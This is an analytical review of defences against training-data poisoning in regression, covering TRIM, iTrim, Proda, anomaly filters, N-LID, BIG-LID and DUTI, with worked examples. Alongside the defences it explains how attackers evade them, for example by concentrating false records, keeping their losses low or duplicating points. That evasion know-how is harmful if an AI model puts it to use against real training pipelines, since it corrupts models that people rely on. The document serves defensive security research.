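Chen and colleagues' method sometimes had an MSE 63,087 times that of an undefended model, and Jagielski and colleagues left it out of their graphs. The method relies on uncorrelated inputs, but the inputs were correlated in all of these data sets.

RANSAC may struggle because its samples are too large. The smallest sample size tested was 25 records. At a poisoning rate of 20%, a random sample of 25 has only about a 0.4% chance of containing no poisoned records, so RANSAC would need about 1,200 draws to be 99% sure of getting a clean one.

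TRIM is still the most accurate of these methods by a wide margin, but it no longer restores the clean model. The poisoning rates are also somewhat uncertain, because Jagielski and colleagues define the poisoning rate and the ratio p/n separately but label the same range of experiments with both. If 20% is the ratio, the poisoning rate is only 16.7%.

### What Theorem 2 guarantees

Jagielski and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error, their Theorem 2. Let D be the clean training data and θ* the model fitted to D alone. Let θ̂ be the global optimum of TRIM's objective, the fit with the lowest loss over all possible selections of n records. If p is smaller than n, there is a group D′ of n − p clean records for which

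MSE(D′, θ̂) ≤ 1/(1 − p/n) · L(D, θ*)

When p/n is 0.2, the factor is 1.25. At a poisoning rate of 20%, p/n is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33.

The proof is short. With 100 clean records and 20 false ones, it runs as follows:

1. The 100 clean records are one of the selections that the optimum has to beat, so its loss cannot exceed the clean loss L(D, θ*).
2. At most 20 of the 100 selected records are false, so at least 80 are clean.
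3. The squared errors on those 80 cannot add up to more than the squared errors on all 100. Dividing by 80 instead of 100 can raise the average by a factor of at most 100/80, which is 1.25.

The theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of the clean data or how the attacker chooses the false records. Earlier guarantees, such as the one for Chen and colleagues' method, needed strong assumptions about the data. For ridge and LASSO, the loss on the right-hand side includes the penalty, which loosens the bound, although Jagielski and colleagues know of no attack that exploits this.

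The TRIM paper informally interprets the theorem to mean that poisoning can increase the MSE by at most a quarter when p/n is 0.2. Its corrected measurements exceed that limit, with a largest increase of 139% at this ratio. For p/n = 0.12, where the theorem's factor is 1.14, the paper reports only that the error stayed below 1.46 times the clean error. These figures do not contradict the theorem, which bounds the training error on part of the clean data, and only for the global optimum.

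The theorem covers only D′, the clean records that the optimum kept, and gives no guarantee for the p clean records that may have been left out. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on D′ should be close to the error on all the clean data, because D′ consists of clean records. That would be true of a random sample, but the optimum kept these records because they fitted well.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model predicts a dose between 0 and 1 from a single input, whether the patient carries a rare gene variant. Eight clean records are for non-carriers with a dose of 0.9, and two are for carriers with doses of 0.1 and 0.3. The clean model predicts 0.9 for non-carriers and 0.2 for carriers, with an MSE of 0.002. An attacker adds two false carrier records, each with a dose of 0.9, so p/n is 0.2.

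TRIM's objective is to find the ten records that a model can fit best. If it leaves out the two honest carriers, the other ten all have a dose of 0.9 and the loss is zero. No other selection achieves this, because the honest carriers' doses differ from each other. The global optimum therefore predicts 0.9 for everyone, and its MSE on the ten clean records is 0.1, 50 times that of the clean model. The theorem still holds, since the error on the eight non-carriers is zero. The false records make up only a sixth of the data, but they are half of the carriers and agree perfectly. Zhao and Wan found similar local majorities in kernel regression.

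### One bad start on six points

The theorem also requires TRIM to find the global optimum, but the algorithm may stop before reaching it. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that no efficient method guarantees finding it. *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) uses branch and bound to search for the optimum, which rules out whole groups of possible selections of points without checking each one. Earlier exact methods were practical only for fairly small data sets.

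The six-point example shows what can happen. TRIM knows that one record is false, so it starts from five of the six.

Suppose the random start leaves out (5, 5). The fit to the other five records is f(x) = 2.72 − 0.12x, with these residuals:

| Record | Residual |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.60 |
| (2, 2) | −0.48 |
| (3, 3) | 0.64 |
| (4, 4) | 1.76 |
| (5, 5), left out | 2.88 |
| (20, 0), poisoned | −0.32 |

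The record with the largest residual is (5, 5), so TRIM leaves it out again and keeps the same five records. The loss does not change, and the algorithm stops. The final fit includes the poisoned point, which has the smallest residual of all six.

There are only six possible starts, and five of them end with the poisoned point in the selection:

| Left out at the start | Left out at the end | Final slope | MSE on the clean records |
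|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.18 | 3.06 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | −0.18 | 3.06 |
| (3, 3) | (5, 5) | −0.12 | 2.92 |
| (4, 4) | (5, 5) | −0.12 | 2.92 |
| (5, 5) | (5, 5) | −0.12 | 2.92 |
| (20, 0) | (20, 0) | 1 | 0 |

After any of the five bad starts, TRIM discards a clean record and keeps the false one. Its fit is then less accurate than least squares without any defence, which has an MSE of 2.57 on the clean records.

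Jagielski and colleagues report that TRIM's accuracy depends strongly on the starting selection, and in the corrected version they suggest fitting all N records first. That always fails in this example, because the fit to all six records gives (5, 5) the largest residual, so TRIM drops it and ends at the slope of −0.12. A random start has a one-in-six chance of success.

Repeated random starts work much better. Only the correct selection has a loss of zero, so a defender who keeps the fit with the lowest loss needs just one start that reaches it. With 20 random starts, the chance of at least one doing so is 97%. Starting from two records, as FAST-LTS does for a line, is better still, because ten of the 15 possible pairs are clean and each clean pair gives y = x immediately.

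### Conditions that favoured TRIM

The false record at (20, 0) lies far outside the range of the clean inputs. Jagielski and colleagues ruled out such records in their tests by requiring every input and output to stay between 0 and 1. This limit reduces the leverage a false record can have, and therefore the risk of masking.

In the six-point example, the equivalent rule would limit both values to the range from 1 to 5. The attacker could then use (5, 1), which combines the highest permitted input with the lowest permitted output. Its leverage is 0.375, compared with 0.97 for (20, 0). Least squares on all six records now gives a slope of 0.5, and the false record has the largest residual, −2.5. TRIM removes the false record when it starts from all six records and from five of the six random starts. The start without (5, 5) still keeps the false record and ends with a slope of 0.2.

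A range check is therefore a useful addition to TRIM, but it tests each column separately. With many inputs, a record can stay within every range and still be unusual in dozens of columns at once. Leverage is also high when a model has many coefficients for the amount of data. If the training third came from the 1,400 selected records, ordinary least squares on the house prices would fit 276 coefficients to fewer than 600 records, including the false ones, and the average leverage could be close to one half. The penalties in ridge and LASSO restrain the fit, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

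Jagielski and colleagues optimised the attacks against ordinary training, not against TRIM, and then tested the defences on the results. Such an attack does more damage by moving each false output as far as possible from the clean line, but this tends to produce points with large residuals, which TRIM is designed to exclude. Stealthy attacks, such as those Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later developed, are designed to avoid creating such conspicuous points.

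Jagielski and colleagues also gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points, which a real defender would not know. If the number it is given is too low, TRIM has to keep some poisoned points even when it ranks every record correctly, and Müller and colleagues found that the error then rises.

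## When the share of poisoned data is unknown: iTrim and Proda

Müller and colleagues measured how much worse TRIM performs when the defender has to guess the number of false records. They poisoned the warfarin, loan and house price data at a rate of 4%, ran TRIM with assumed rates between 0% and 10%, trained regression models on the records it kept and computed their error on separate test data. The error was lowest when the guess was right and rose when it was too low or too high. These rates are given as p/n, so 4% corresponds to a poisoning rate of 3.8%.

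### What a wrong guess costs

If the defender's guess is too low, some poison stays in the data. When it is too high, TRIM also removes the honest records that fit worst, which may be the rare cases the model could learn most from. The gene variant example had ten honest patients, eight without the variant and two carriers whose doses differed. If nobody attacks this data set but the defender still assumes two false records, TRIM starting from a fit to all ten patients discards both carriers, because only they have any residual. The model then has no data on carriers.

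Cross-validation is the usual way to choose a setting like the assumed rate. It trains a model with each candidate setting on part of the data, measures the error on the rest and keeps the setting with the lowest error. Müller and colleagues reject it here because the held-out records may include false ones. If the false records are scattered through the data, each held-out part contains about the same share of them as the training part. A model trained on this mixture predicts it with the smallest squared error, so with enough data cross-validation is biased towards an assumed rate of zero.

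### iTrim: watching the training loss

Müller and colleagues' own defence, iTrim, uses the training loss instead, which requires no clean data. It works as follows:

1. Choose the highest plausible rate and divide the range from zero up to it into equal steps.
2. Run TRIM at each of these rates, train the model on the records it keeps and note the training loss.
3. Take the first rate at which the loss differs from the loss one step earlier by less than a threshold t, and return the records that TRIM kept at that rate.

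The loss falls steeply while each step still removes poisoned records with very large residuals, then slowly once only clean records are left, so the curve has a kink at the true poisoning rate. On the warfarin data with 4% poison, the training loss dropped to almost zero at an assumed rate of 4% and hardly changed at higher rates. The test error was also lowest at 4%.

The rule in step 3 selects a rate only once the change from the previous step is small, so it picks the rate one step after the kink, which would be 6% in the warfarin example. It also cannot select zero, which has no earlier step to compare with, so it discards a few honest records even when nobody has poisoned the data. Müller and colleagues used six rates from 0% to 14%, which makes each step 2.8 percentage points, so the loss of honest records is modest.

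### The warfarin test

The warfarin data come from 59 contributors, who each supplied 1.7% of the records on average. Müller and colleagues added 2% false records, about as many as one contributor could supply. To use their attack, Flip, an attacker needs a smaller data set of the same kind but no knowledge of the model or the training data. Flip copies real patients' records and changes only the dose, moving it to the far end of the permitted range.

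The table gives the mean absolute error of the predicted doses, presumably in mg a week, for all seven models.

| Model | Clean data | 2% poison | 2% poison, with iTrim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's loss | 8.40 | 8.46 | 8.41 |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 8.41 |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 8.51 |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 8.49 |
| Elastic net (ridge and LASSO penalties combined) | 8.52 | 11.07 | 8.51 |
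| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 9.86 |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 11.19 |
| Median | 8.49 | 11.07 | 8.51 |

Müller and colleagues call a dose acceptable if it is within 20% of the correct one. The attack reduced the number of patients with an acceptable dose by 21% in the median model. With iTrim, the median reduction was zero, and the largest, for support vector regression, was 2.9%. In the same table, Huber's loss without any filter did slightly better on the poisoned data than ridge regression with iTrim, and it needs no estimate of the poisoning rate.

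Müller and colleagues then repeated the test on 26 data sets with poisoning rates up to 10%. At 4%, Flip doubled the MSE of most models. They compared iTrim with TRIM at a fixed guess of 14%, to imitate a defender who prefers to guess too high. The models had lower errors with iTrim, especially when the true rate was below 8%, and the gap narrowed as the true rate approached the guess. This shows that estimating the rate is better than always overestimating it, but not that iTrim can match a TRIM that knows the true rate.

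### When the kink disappears

Flip creates enormous errors, which makes the kink easy to find. A calculation shows what happens with smaller ones. Suppose that outputs run from 0 to 1, that honest records deviate from the true line by normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that 4% of all records are false. If the fit stays on the true line, removing the records with the largest residuals changes the training loss as follows:

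| Share removed | Loss if false records are 0.8 off the line | Loss if false records are 0.1 off the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0280 | 0.0028 |
| 2% | 0.0155 | 0.0025 |
| 4% | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 6% | 0.0022 | 0.0021 |
| 8% | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

With errors of 0.8, the loss falls by about 0.013 at each of the first two steps and then by only 0.0003. With errors of 0.1, there is no such kink. About 4.4% of all records are honest ones that lie more than 0.1 from the line, and trimming removes these first. Even a defender who knows that the rate is 4% therefore removes only honest records and keeps every false one. However, errors this small limit the damage, since 4% of records that are 0.1 too high raise the average prediction by only 0.004. The damage can be much larger if the false records are concentrated among a small group of similar cases.

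Masking can hide the kink in the loss curve even when a false record is grossly wrong. In the six-point example, removing the false record reduces the training loss from 2.21 to zero. But if TRIM starts from a fit to all six records, it keeps the false one whether the defender assumes one, two or three false records. The loss then falls gradually, from 2.21 to 1.28, 0.69 and 0.22, with no kink to show how many records to remove.

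The threshold t also depends on an unstated assumption about the noise in honest data. Müller and colleagues set it to 0.001 and report that values from 0.0001 to 0.05 work about equally well. In the table above, a threshold of 0.0001 would be too low, because the loss keeps falling by more than that after all the false records are gone. The upper end of the range is also puzzling. If the loss is an MSE and the predictions stay between 0 and 1, a step of 2.8 points can lower it by at most about 0.028, so with a threshold of 0.05 iTrim would always stop at its first step.

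There is a theoretical reason why some such assumption is necessary. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, study methods that estimate a distribution or a property of it, such as the average. If the user supplies an upper bound β on the share of bad data, such a method typically has an error of at most f(β), but there is no guarantee if the true share is higher than β. Jain and colleagues run the method with a series of bounds and choose the smallest β whose estimate lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate for every larger bound β′. The error of the chosen estimate is at most about three times the error guaranteed when the true share is known. Unlike iTrim, the procedure compares estimates and ignores the training loss. Their paper leaves open whether it extends to regression.

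The procedure works only if the user knows f, which often depends on how noisy the honest data are. Jain and colleagues show that no method can succeed in general when both the noise and the share of bad data are unknown. Suppose nine tenths of the observations are 0 and the rest all have some other value. The true quantity may always be 0, with an attacker responsible for the other tenth, or all the data may be honest and vary. The two cases produce identical data but require different estimates.

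Some robust methods depend much less on the assumed rate than TRIM does. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested several methods of estimating an average from data with 20% corruption, using assumed rates from 1% to 46%. The error of most methods hardly changed, and only one did worse when the assumed rate was too low. Another method used the assumed rate only to decide how many records to remove in each round, and stopped when a separate test no longer detected corruption. With a low guess, it took more rounds but still removed the bad records. These results concern averages, and regression adds the problem of leverage.

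### Why Huber's loss failed in 2018 and worked here

The poisoned warfarin records barely affected the model trained with Huber's loss, but in the house-price tests by Jagielski and colleagues, such a model had more than three times the error of an undefended ridge model. The difference lies in how the attacks choose their inputs. Flip copies them from real patients, so a false record usually has no more leverage than a genuine one, and capping the influence of its residual is enough to limit its effect. The attack on house prices optimised the inputs as well, and Huber's loss does not limit the effect of an extreme input. The poisoning rates also differed (2% here, up to 20% in the 2018 tests), but models trained with Huber's loss were also among the most resistant on the 26 data sets at rates up to 10%.

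Jagielski and colleagues give another explanation, that their false records resemble honest ones. This is doubtful for StatP, a simpler attack in the same paper. StatP draws records with the same averages and correlations as the training data, but then moves each input to one end of its range. Müller and colleagues point out that real records rarely have every input at an extreme, so the false ones form isolated clusters.

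The same isolation explains why StatP hardly affected neural networks, raising the MSE of one only from 0.051 to 0.055 at a rate of 10%. A flexible model can fit a distant cluster of false records without changing its predictions for real ones, whereas a linear model has to change its predictions everywhere. Flip places its false outputs among the real inputs, where no model can fit both, and 2% of such records raised the neural network's error on the warfarin data by 23%. Huber's loss and the neural network therefore have opposite weaknesses, and an attacker who knows which model the defender uses can choose the inputs to suit.

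### Proda: many small groups

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, do not try to estimate the rate. They advise a defender who doesn't know it to assume 20%, which they consider the highest realistic value. Their defence, Proda, proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a small group of γ records at random and fit the model to it.
2. Find the n records closest to this fit, where n is the assumed number of clean records.
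3. Fit the model again to those n records and note its MSE on them.
4. Repeat this for many groups and keep the selection with the lowest MSE.

This closely resembles FAST-LTS with a single concentration step for each start. It avoids TRIM's problem of starting from a large selection that almost certainly contains poison, but it needs at least one group without poison. The number of groups comes from the formula RANSAC uses for its number of draws, but Wen and colleagues accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance that every group contains poison.

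For a model with five inputs and a constant, the smallest usable group has six records. If 20% of the data is poisoned, the probability that such a group contains no poisoned records is 0.8⁶, or 26%, and 38 groups are enough. A group of 50 is free of poisoned records about once in 70,000 draws, so Proda requires about 807,000 groups.

Larger groups are still useful, because a fit to six noisy records can be poor even if none of them is poisoned. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, the results became stable only when γ approached the square of the number of inputs. They therefore cut their four data sets (house prices, loans, warfarin and bicycle hire) to between three and eight inputs each. With all 275 columns of the house price data, Proda would have to draw about 6 × 10²⁷ groups.

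Wen and colleagues present Proda as faster than TRIM in the worst case. They obtain TRIM's worst case by counting every selection it could possibly go through, but in practice it stops after a few dozen rounds. By their own figures, TRIM takes 0.021 seconds on average, while Proda takes from 0.021 seconds with groups of four to more than two hours with groups of 60. They calculated these times from the number of rounds, apparently assuming a thousand rounds per second. Proda was also no more accurate. With small groups it did worse than TRIM on three of the four data sets, and with large groups the two were about equal.

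### A stronger attack and a misleading measure

Wen and colleagues tested Proda against a new attack, Nopt, which maximises the error on the whole training set, including the false records. The older attack by Jagielski and colleagues maximises the error on clean records. At a poisoning rate of 20%, Nopt produced a higher MSE than the older attack for all four models on all four data sets, and about four times as high on the bicycle data. However, the MSE appears to be calculated on the poisoned training set, so it includes the errors on the false records, and a high value does not prove that the model predicts clean cases any worse.

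The same problem affects the results for the defence. The following figures are for LASSO under a Nopt attack at a rate of 20%, with groups of 70 records:

| Data set | Clean data | No defence | Proda, assuming 10% | Proda, assuming 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.14 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| Bicycle hire | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.068 | practically 0 |

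Guessing too low again leaves poison in the data, though the error is still lower than the undefended model's. With the correct guess, Proda seems to do better than a model trained on clean data. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Proda also removes poor records from the clean data, which helps the model generalise. A simpler explanation is that they measured the MSE on the records that Proda kept. Removing the worst-fitting records lowers this MSE whether or not they are poisoned, just as iTrim's training loss keeps falling after it has removed all the poisoned records.

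This also explains why the two papers give different advice. On house prices with 4% poison, Proda's MSE was 0.012 when the assumed rate was correct and 0.002 when it was 20%, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the only drawback of a high guess is more computing time. Müller and colleagues measured error on separate test data, which is what matters to a user of the model, and found that a high guess makes predictions worse.

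Assuming that 20% of the data is poisoned also doesn't protect against an attacker who controls more than 20%. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, whose own defence BayesClean needs no assumed rate, found that Proda and TRIM usually perform well at low poisoning rates and worse at high ones. They suspect that beyond a certain number, poisoned points shift the model so far towards themselves that their errors can be smaller than those of the clean records.

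## Anomaly detection before training: filters, neighbourhood scores and trusted data

TRIM, iTrim and Proda score a record by its distance from a fitted model. Anomaly detectors can use other measures, such as the record's distance from the average record or from its nearest neighbours. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five common detectors against attacks designed to evade them.

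Their models were linear classifiers, not regression models. One separated spam from legitimate mail in the Enron collection using 5,116 word counts, and another separated positive from negative IMDB film reviews using 89,527.

### Five ways to score a record

The defender gives every training record a score, deletes the 5% of each class with the highest scores and trains the model on the rest. With x for a record's inputs, y for its label and μ for the average inputs of a class, the five scores are:

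- **Distance to the centre:** ‖x − μ_y‖, the distance from the average of all records with the same label.
- **Slab:** |(μ₁ − μ₂)·(x − μ_y)|, which counts only differences along the line between the two class centres.
- **Training loss:** the record's loss under a model trained on all the data.
- **Singular-value decomposition (SVD):** the part of x that lies outside the few main directions of the data. Koh and colleagues used just enough directions to leave less than 5% of the squared total unexplained.
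- **Nearest neighbours:** the distance to the fifth nearest record.

The defender has to compute the centres, the directions and the model from data that already contain the poison.

In the main tests by Koh and colleagues, the attacker added false records equal to 3% of the clean ones, or about 124 emails in the Enron data. Each filter was allowed to remove 5% of the records, so a perfect one could have deleted all the false ones. They ran each filter separately and judged an attack by its result against the filter that worked best against it. Test error still rose from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

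The filters stopped older attacks that were not designed to evade them. An improved version of one such attack raised the error on Enron to only 10% against the loss filter, though this is still more than three times the error without poisoning.

The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. Without access to the test set, the strongest attack reached 19.0% on Enron instead of 23.7%. The loss filter hindered the attack more when the attacker was wrong about the defender's loss function or optimisation algorithm. The attacks were also less effective on two image data sets where the clean error was about 1%.

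### Why coordinated points look normal

The six-point example shows how coordination affects the scores. Regression has no classes, so all records share one centre and the slab score has no direct counterpart. The example treats the output as an extra column, and it uses one neighbour for the neighbour score and one direction for the SVD score.

| Score | Highest clean score, one false record | False record at (20, 0) | Highest clean score, two false records | Each of two copies of (20, 0) |
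|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the centre | 5.06 | 14.39 | 6.95 | 12.33 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.41 | 15.81 | 1.41 | 0 |
| SVD | 4.29 | 2.68 | 4.65 | 1.37 |
| Training loss (size of the residual) | 2.39 | 0.66 | 2.43 | 0.34 |

The neighbour score catches a single false record easily, but adding a second copy reduces that record's score to zero. With five neighbours, the attacker would need six records close together. The SVD score fails even with one false record, because the main direction turns towards it and (5, 5) becomes the most suspicious record. A second copy turns the main direction further.

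Distance to the centre still works, because a few records cannot move an average far unless they are far away. An attacker can evade this check by keeping false records within the normal distance. The false record at (5, 1) is within the range of the clean data and lies 2.36 from the centre of the six-point dataset, closer than the honest record at (1, 1), which lies 2.87 away.

Koh and colleagues combined the two approaches by keeping each false record within the limits of the centre and slab filters and concentrating the records in a few places to pass the other filters. When they did not concentrate the records in one attack, the error stayed at or below 11% against the loss and SVD filters.

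An attack can be just as strong when its false records are concentrated at a few points. Koh and colleagues consider two common types of two-class model, protected by a fixed filter with a convex acceptance region. They prove that two distinct false records, repeated as often as necessary, can produce any model that a more varied set could. Deleting exact duplicates does not help, because the attacker can add a little noise to each copy.

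Their proof does not cover least squares, but a similar result holds there. False records affect the fitted line only through the sum of their residuals and the sum of their residuals multiplied by their inputs. An attacker can replace the false records above the final line with the same number of copies of a single record, whose residual is their average residual and whose input is the average of their inputs, weighted by residual. Both sums stay the same, so the line does not change, and no copy has a larger residual than the largest among the records replaced. The false records below the line can be replaced in the same way.

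A larger share of poison can also distort the filter. Koh and colleagues tested this on handwritten 1s and 7s, with poisoned records equal to 30% of the clean ones. An attack designed for a fixed filter raised the error by 1.1 percentage points, while one that accounted for how the poison would change the filter raised it by 7.5 points. None of their attacks tried to make a filter delete useful clean records, though doing so could have increased the damage.

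### Low losses and strong penalties

The loss filter works only if the model fits poisoned points badly. Koh and colleagues got around this by first choosing a bad model for the defender to learn, then using only false records that this model would fit well. When such an attack succeeds, the trained model is close to the chosen one, so the false records have low losses, which masks them from the filter.

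Koh and colleagues compare the loss filter to TRIM, although the filter removes records only once. TRIM's extra rounds do not help if the first fit is already closer to the poisoned records than to the clean ones, as with the bad starts in the six-point example.

A defender might also penalise large weights more strongly to limit the effect of any single record. Koh and colleagues warn that this can make a classifier more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit the few false records. With the loss they used, a record stops affecting the fit once the model classifies it correctly by a sufficient margin, so a false record that the model cannot fit keeps affecting it.

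This warning may not apply to regression, where the squared loss has no such cutoff. *Closing the BIG-LID* (Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues) varied the penalty λ of a nonlinear ridge model from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁴ and found that the attack did less damage as the penalty grew. But a very strong penalty also limits what the model can learn from honest records.

### What a filter loses in regression

In classification, a filter can compare each record with others that have the same label. A spam email labelled as legitimate is compared with legitimate mail and may look out of place. Regression outputs do not sort records into groups like this. Filters that check only the inputs cannot detect an attack like Flip, which falsifies only the output.

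Adding the output as an extra column helps little when there are many inputs. In the house price data, two houses that differ in one categorical variable usually differ by 1 in two of that variable's columns. If they differ in eight such variables, they are at least 4 apart. If two houses are 4 apart and have the same price, changing one price by half of the full range increases the distance to only 4.03, which would barely affect a filter based on distance.

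Among anomaly scores, training loss carries over best to regression because it compares each output with the value the model predicts from the inputs. But it also depends most directly on the model's fit, which the attacker is trying to distort.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two defences developed for regression measure how a record's neighbours are spread around it. They use local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If records are spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a plane, it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. LID estimates m from the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

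LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_max)]

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th neighbour and r_max is the distance to the farthest of the k. A record in a dense region has some neighbours much closer than others, so many of the ratios rᵢ/r_max are small and its LID is low. An isolated record is almost equally far from all its neighbours, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to zero and the LID is high. In the six-point example with k = 3, the clean records have LIDs of 2.0 or 2.2, while the LID of (20, 0) is 22.5.

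### N-LID: comparing a record with its neighbours

The N-LID score, introduced in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, is a ratio:

N-LID(x) = average LID of the k nearest neighbours / LID(x)

The defence rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, giving each record a value v, and then fits a ridge model in which each record has the weight

β = 1 − √(2v − v²)

The record with the lowest N-LID gets a weight of 1 and the one with the highest gets 0. The weight drops quickly in between, to 0.13 at v = 0.5. The paper also tested gentler weight functions, which preserve more honest records, but this steep one worked best on most of the data sets. The paper suggests the data were redundant enough for the model to lose some honest records without much harm.

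N-LID is high when a record's own LID is *lower* than that of its neighbours, so an isolated record scores low. In the six-point example, the false record, (20, 0), has an N-LID of 0.09, while the clean records have values between 0.97 and 1.08. It would therefore get the full weight of 1, and the clean records would get almost none. Six records are far too few for this method, which the paper tuned with k between 10 and 100, but the formula also gives isolated records more weight in larger data sets.

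In the paper's house price data, poisoned points tended to have higher N-LID scores. One scored 2.89, meaning its neighbours' average LID was almost three times its own. This may be because the attack pushed false records close together. A record with a few very close neighbours and others much farther away has a low LID. If so, N-LID could detect small groups that pass the nearest-neighbour filter. It would be less useful against a group with more than k members, because all the nearest neighbours of each false record could also be false. At a poisoning rate of 20%, even a training set of 840 records contains 168 poisoned points, more than the largest k.

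The tests used an attack by Jagielski and colleagues at rates of up to 20%. The table shows the average MSE under the stronger version of this attack, compared with that of an undefended ridge model:

| Data set | Inputs | N-LID | TRIM | RANSAC | Huber's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 274 | −67% | −38% | +53% | +100% |
| Loans | 88 | −12% | −2% | +33% | +22% |
| Radio transmissions | 111 | 0% | +32% | +20% | +29% |
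| Power grid | 12 | −3% | −7% | −6% | −7% |
| Computer hardware | 6 | −76% | −86% | −70% | −36% |

N-LID did best on the three data sets with many inputs, but on one of them it was no better than having no defence. That one simulated a network of radio receivers estimating how likely each transmitter is to be hostile. TRIM did better with few inputs. It also did slightly better than N-LID on house prices under the weaker version of the attack, reducing the error by 70%, compared with 68% for N-LID.

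Another version of N-LID did even better on house prices, but it requires the score distributions of clean and poisoned records. A defender could estimate these only by simulating an attack, relying on earlier experience or having an expert label some of the records.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that the stronger attack raised the undefended model's error on house prices by 25.6%. Reversing this increase would reduce the error by only about 20%, so the reported 67% reduction would make the defended model far more accurate than one trained on clean data. The figures would be consistent if the attack had multiplied the error by 25.6 and the paper had misreported that factor as a percentage.

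*Defending Regression Learners* also found a flaw in the published code for TRIM. The code placed the false records after the clean ones and began with the first n rows, so TRIM started from exactly the clean data. The paper shuffled the rows before running TRIM and got worse results. This may be the bug that Jagielski and colleagues later corrected.

The attack in these tests did not account for N-LID, so the results do not show how the defence would perform against an attacker who knew about it.

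### BIG-LID: treating isolation as a warning sign

BIG-LID, published in 2021 for nonlinear regression, uses LID in the opposite way. It treats a high LID as a sign of poison. Weerasinghe and colleagues first narrow the search, because poisoned points are too rare for their LIDs to stand out in the whole training set. The defence works as follows:

1. Train the model on all the data and measure its error on a separate validation set.
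2. Calculate how strongly a small change to each training record would affect that error, and select the most influential records. About half of these should be poisoned.
3. Fit two bell curves to the logarithms of the selected records' LIDs. Mark as suspicious the records that probably belong to the curve with the higher values.
4. Give all suspicious records a low weight and train the model again.
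5. Repeat from step 2, ignoring records already marked, and finally return the model with the lowest validation error.

Influence alone could not separate poisoned from honest records, and the LID step also made mistakes. By the eightieth round, the list of suspects contained more than half of the poisoned points and a smaller share of the honest records. Most of these poisoned points were found in the early rounds, while the number of wrongly marked honest records grew steadily. Deleting the suspects made the predictions worse, so BIG-LID only reduces their weight.

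At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack raised an undefended model's MSE by 7.4% on appliance data, 24.4% on house prices and 28.8% on heart disease data. With BIG-LID, the increase stayed below 5% on the appliance and house price data at poisoning rates of up to 6%. TRIM, RANSAC and Huber loss usually did worse than no defence. Weerasinghe and colleagues suspect that TRIM did badly because it removed clean records, which nonlinear models need more than linear ones do.

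They also tested a defence-aware attack, designed to raise the model's error while lowering the LID of the false records. At a rate of 10%, the attack increased the MSE by less than 1% on all three data sets.

The attack's failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The attack followed gradients, but a false record's nearest neighbours change as it moves, so the gradient at one position can be misleading. Weerasinghe and colleagues say this is why the attack failed. They cite *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) in support, but its title is a warning against trusting this kind of obstacle. A different search method might not have the same problem.

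An attacker might evade the defence more simply by placing identical copies of a poisoned point, as in the concentrated attacks by Koh and colleagues. Two copies of (20, 0) are at distance zero from each other, and the LID of each copy approaches zero as that distance does, so BIG-LID would rate the pair as less suspicious than any honest record. Neither Koh and colleagues nor Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this attack against BIG-LID.

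### Trusted data and DUTI

BIG-LID does not require the poisoning rate as an input, but it uses the validation set both to find influential records and to choose the final model. If the validation set contains poisoned records, BIG-LID may choose the model that fits those records.

DUTI, which Zhang, Zhu and Wright published in 2018, requires a trusted set of clean records. It uses this set to rank the training records by how likely their labels are to be wrong, so that an analyst can check the most suspect ones. According to Weerasinghe and colleagues, its original purpose was to correct wrong labels. When they used it as an automatic defence, they trained on the n records ranked least likely to be mislabelled. A defender who does the same has to estimate how many records are clean, as with TRIM.

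A simplified version of the idea works on the six points. The distorted line is f(x) = 3.26 − 0.13x. Suppose the defender has one trusted record and looks for the smallest change to a single training output that would make the refitted line pass through it. The size of the change depends on how strongly each output affects the prediction at the trusted input. The result depends on which record the defender trusts:

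| Trusted record | Smallest correction to one output | Record under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| (15, 15) | Raise the output of (20, 0) by 20 | The false one |
| (2, 2) | Lower the output of (1, 1) by 4.1 | An honest one |
| (15, 1.3) | Practically none | None |

Using the first trusted record, the defence finds the false record and restores its correct output of 20, because the false record strongly affects predictions at high inputs. Correcting the prediction at input 15 by changing (5, 5) instead would require a change of about 100.

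The second trusted record is equally accurate but lies at an input of 2, far from the false record. The distorted line is about 1 too high there, and the nearby honest records affect that prediction much more than the false one does. A trusted set drawn only from routine cases could lead a defender to blame honest records in the same way, while the poison distorts predictions for rare cases.

In the third row, the attacker has also falsified the trusted record, which now matches the distorted line, so the check detects no problem. Falsifying only part of the trusted set still has some effect, because each false record reduces the error that should raise suspicion.

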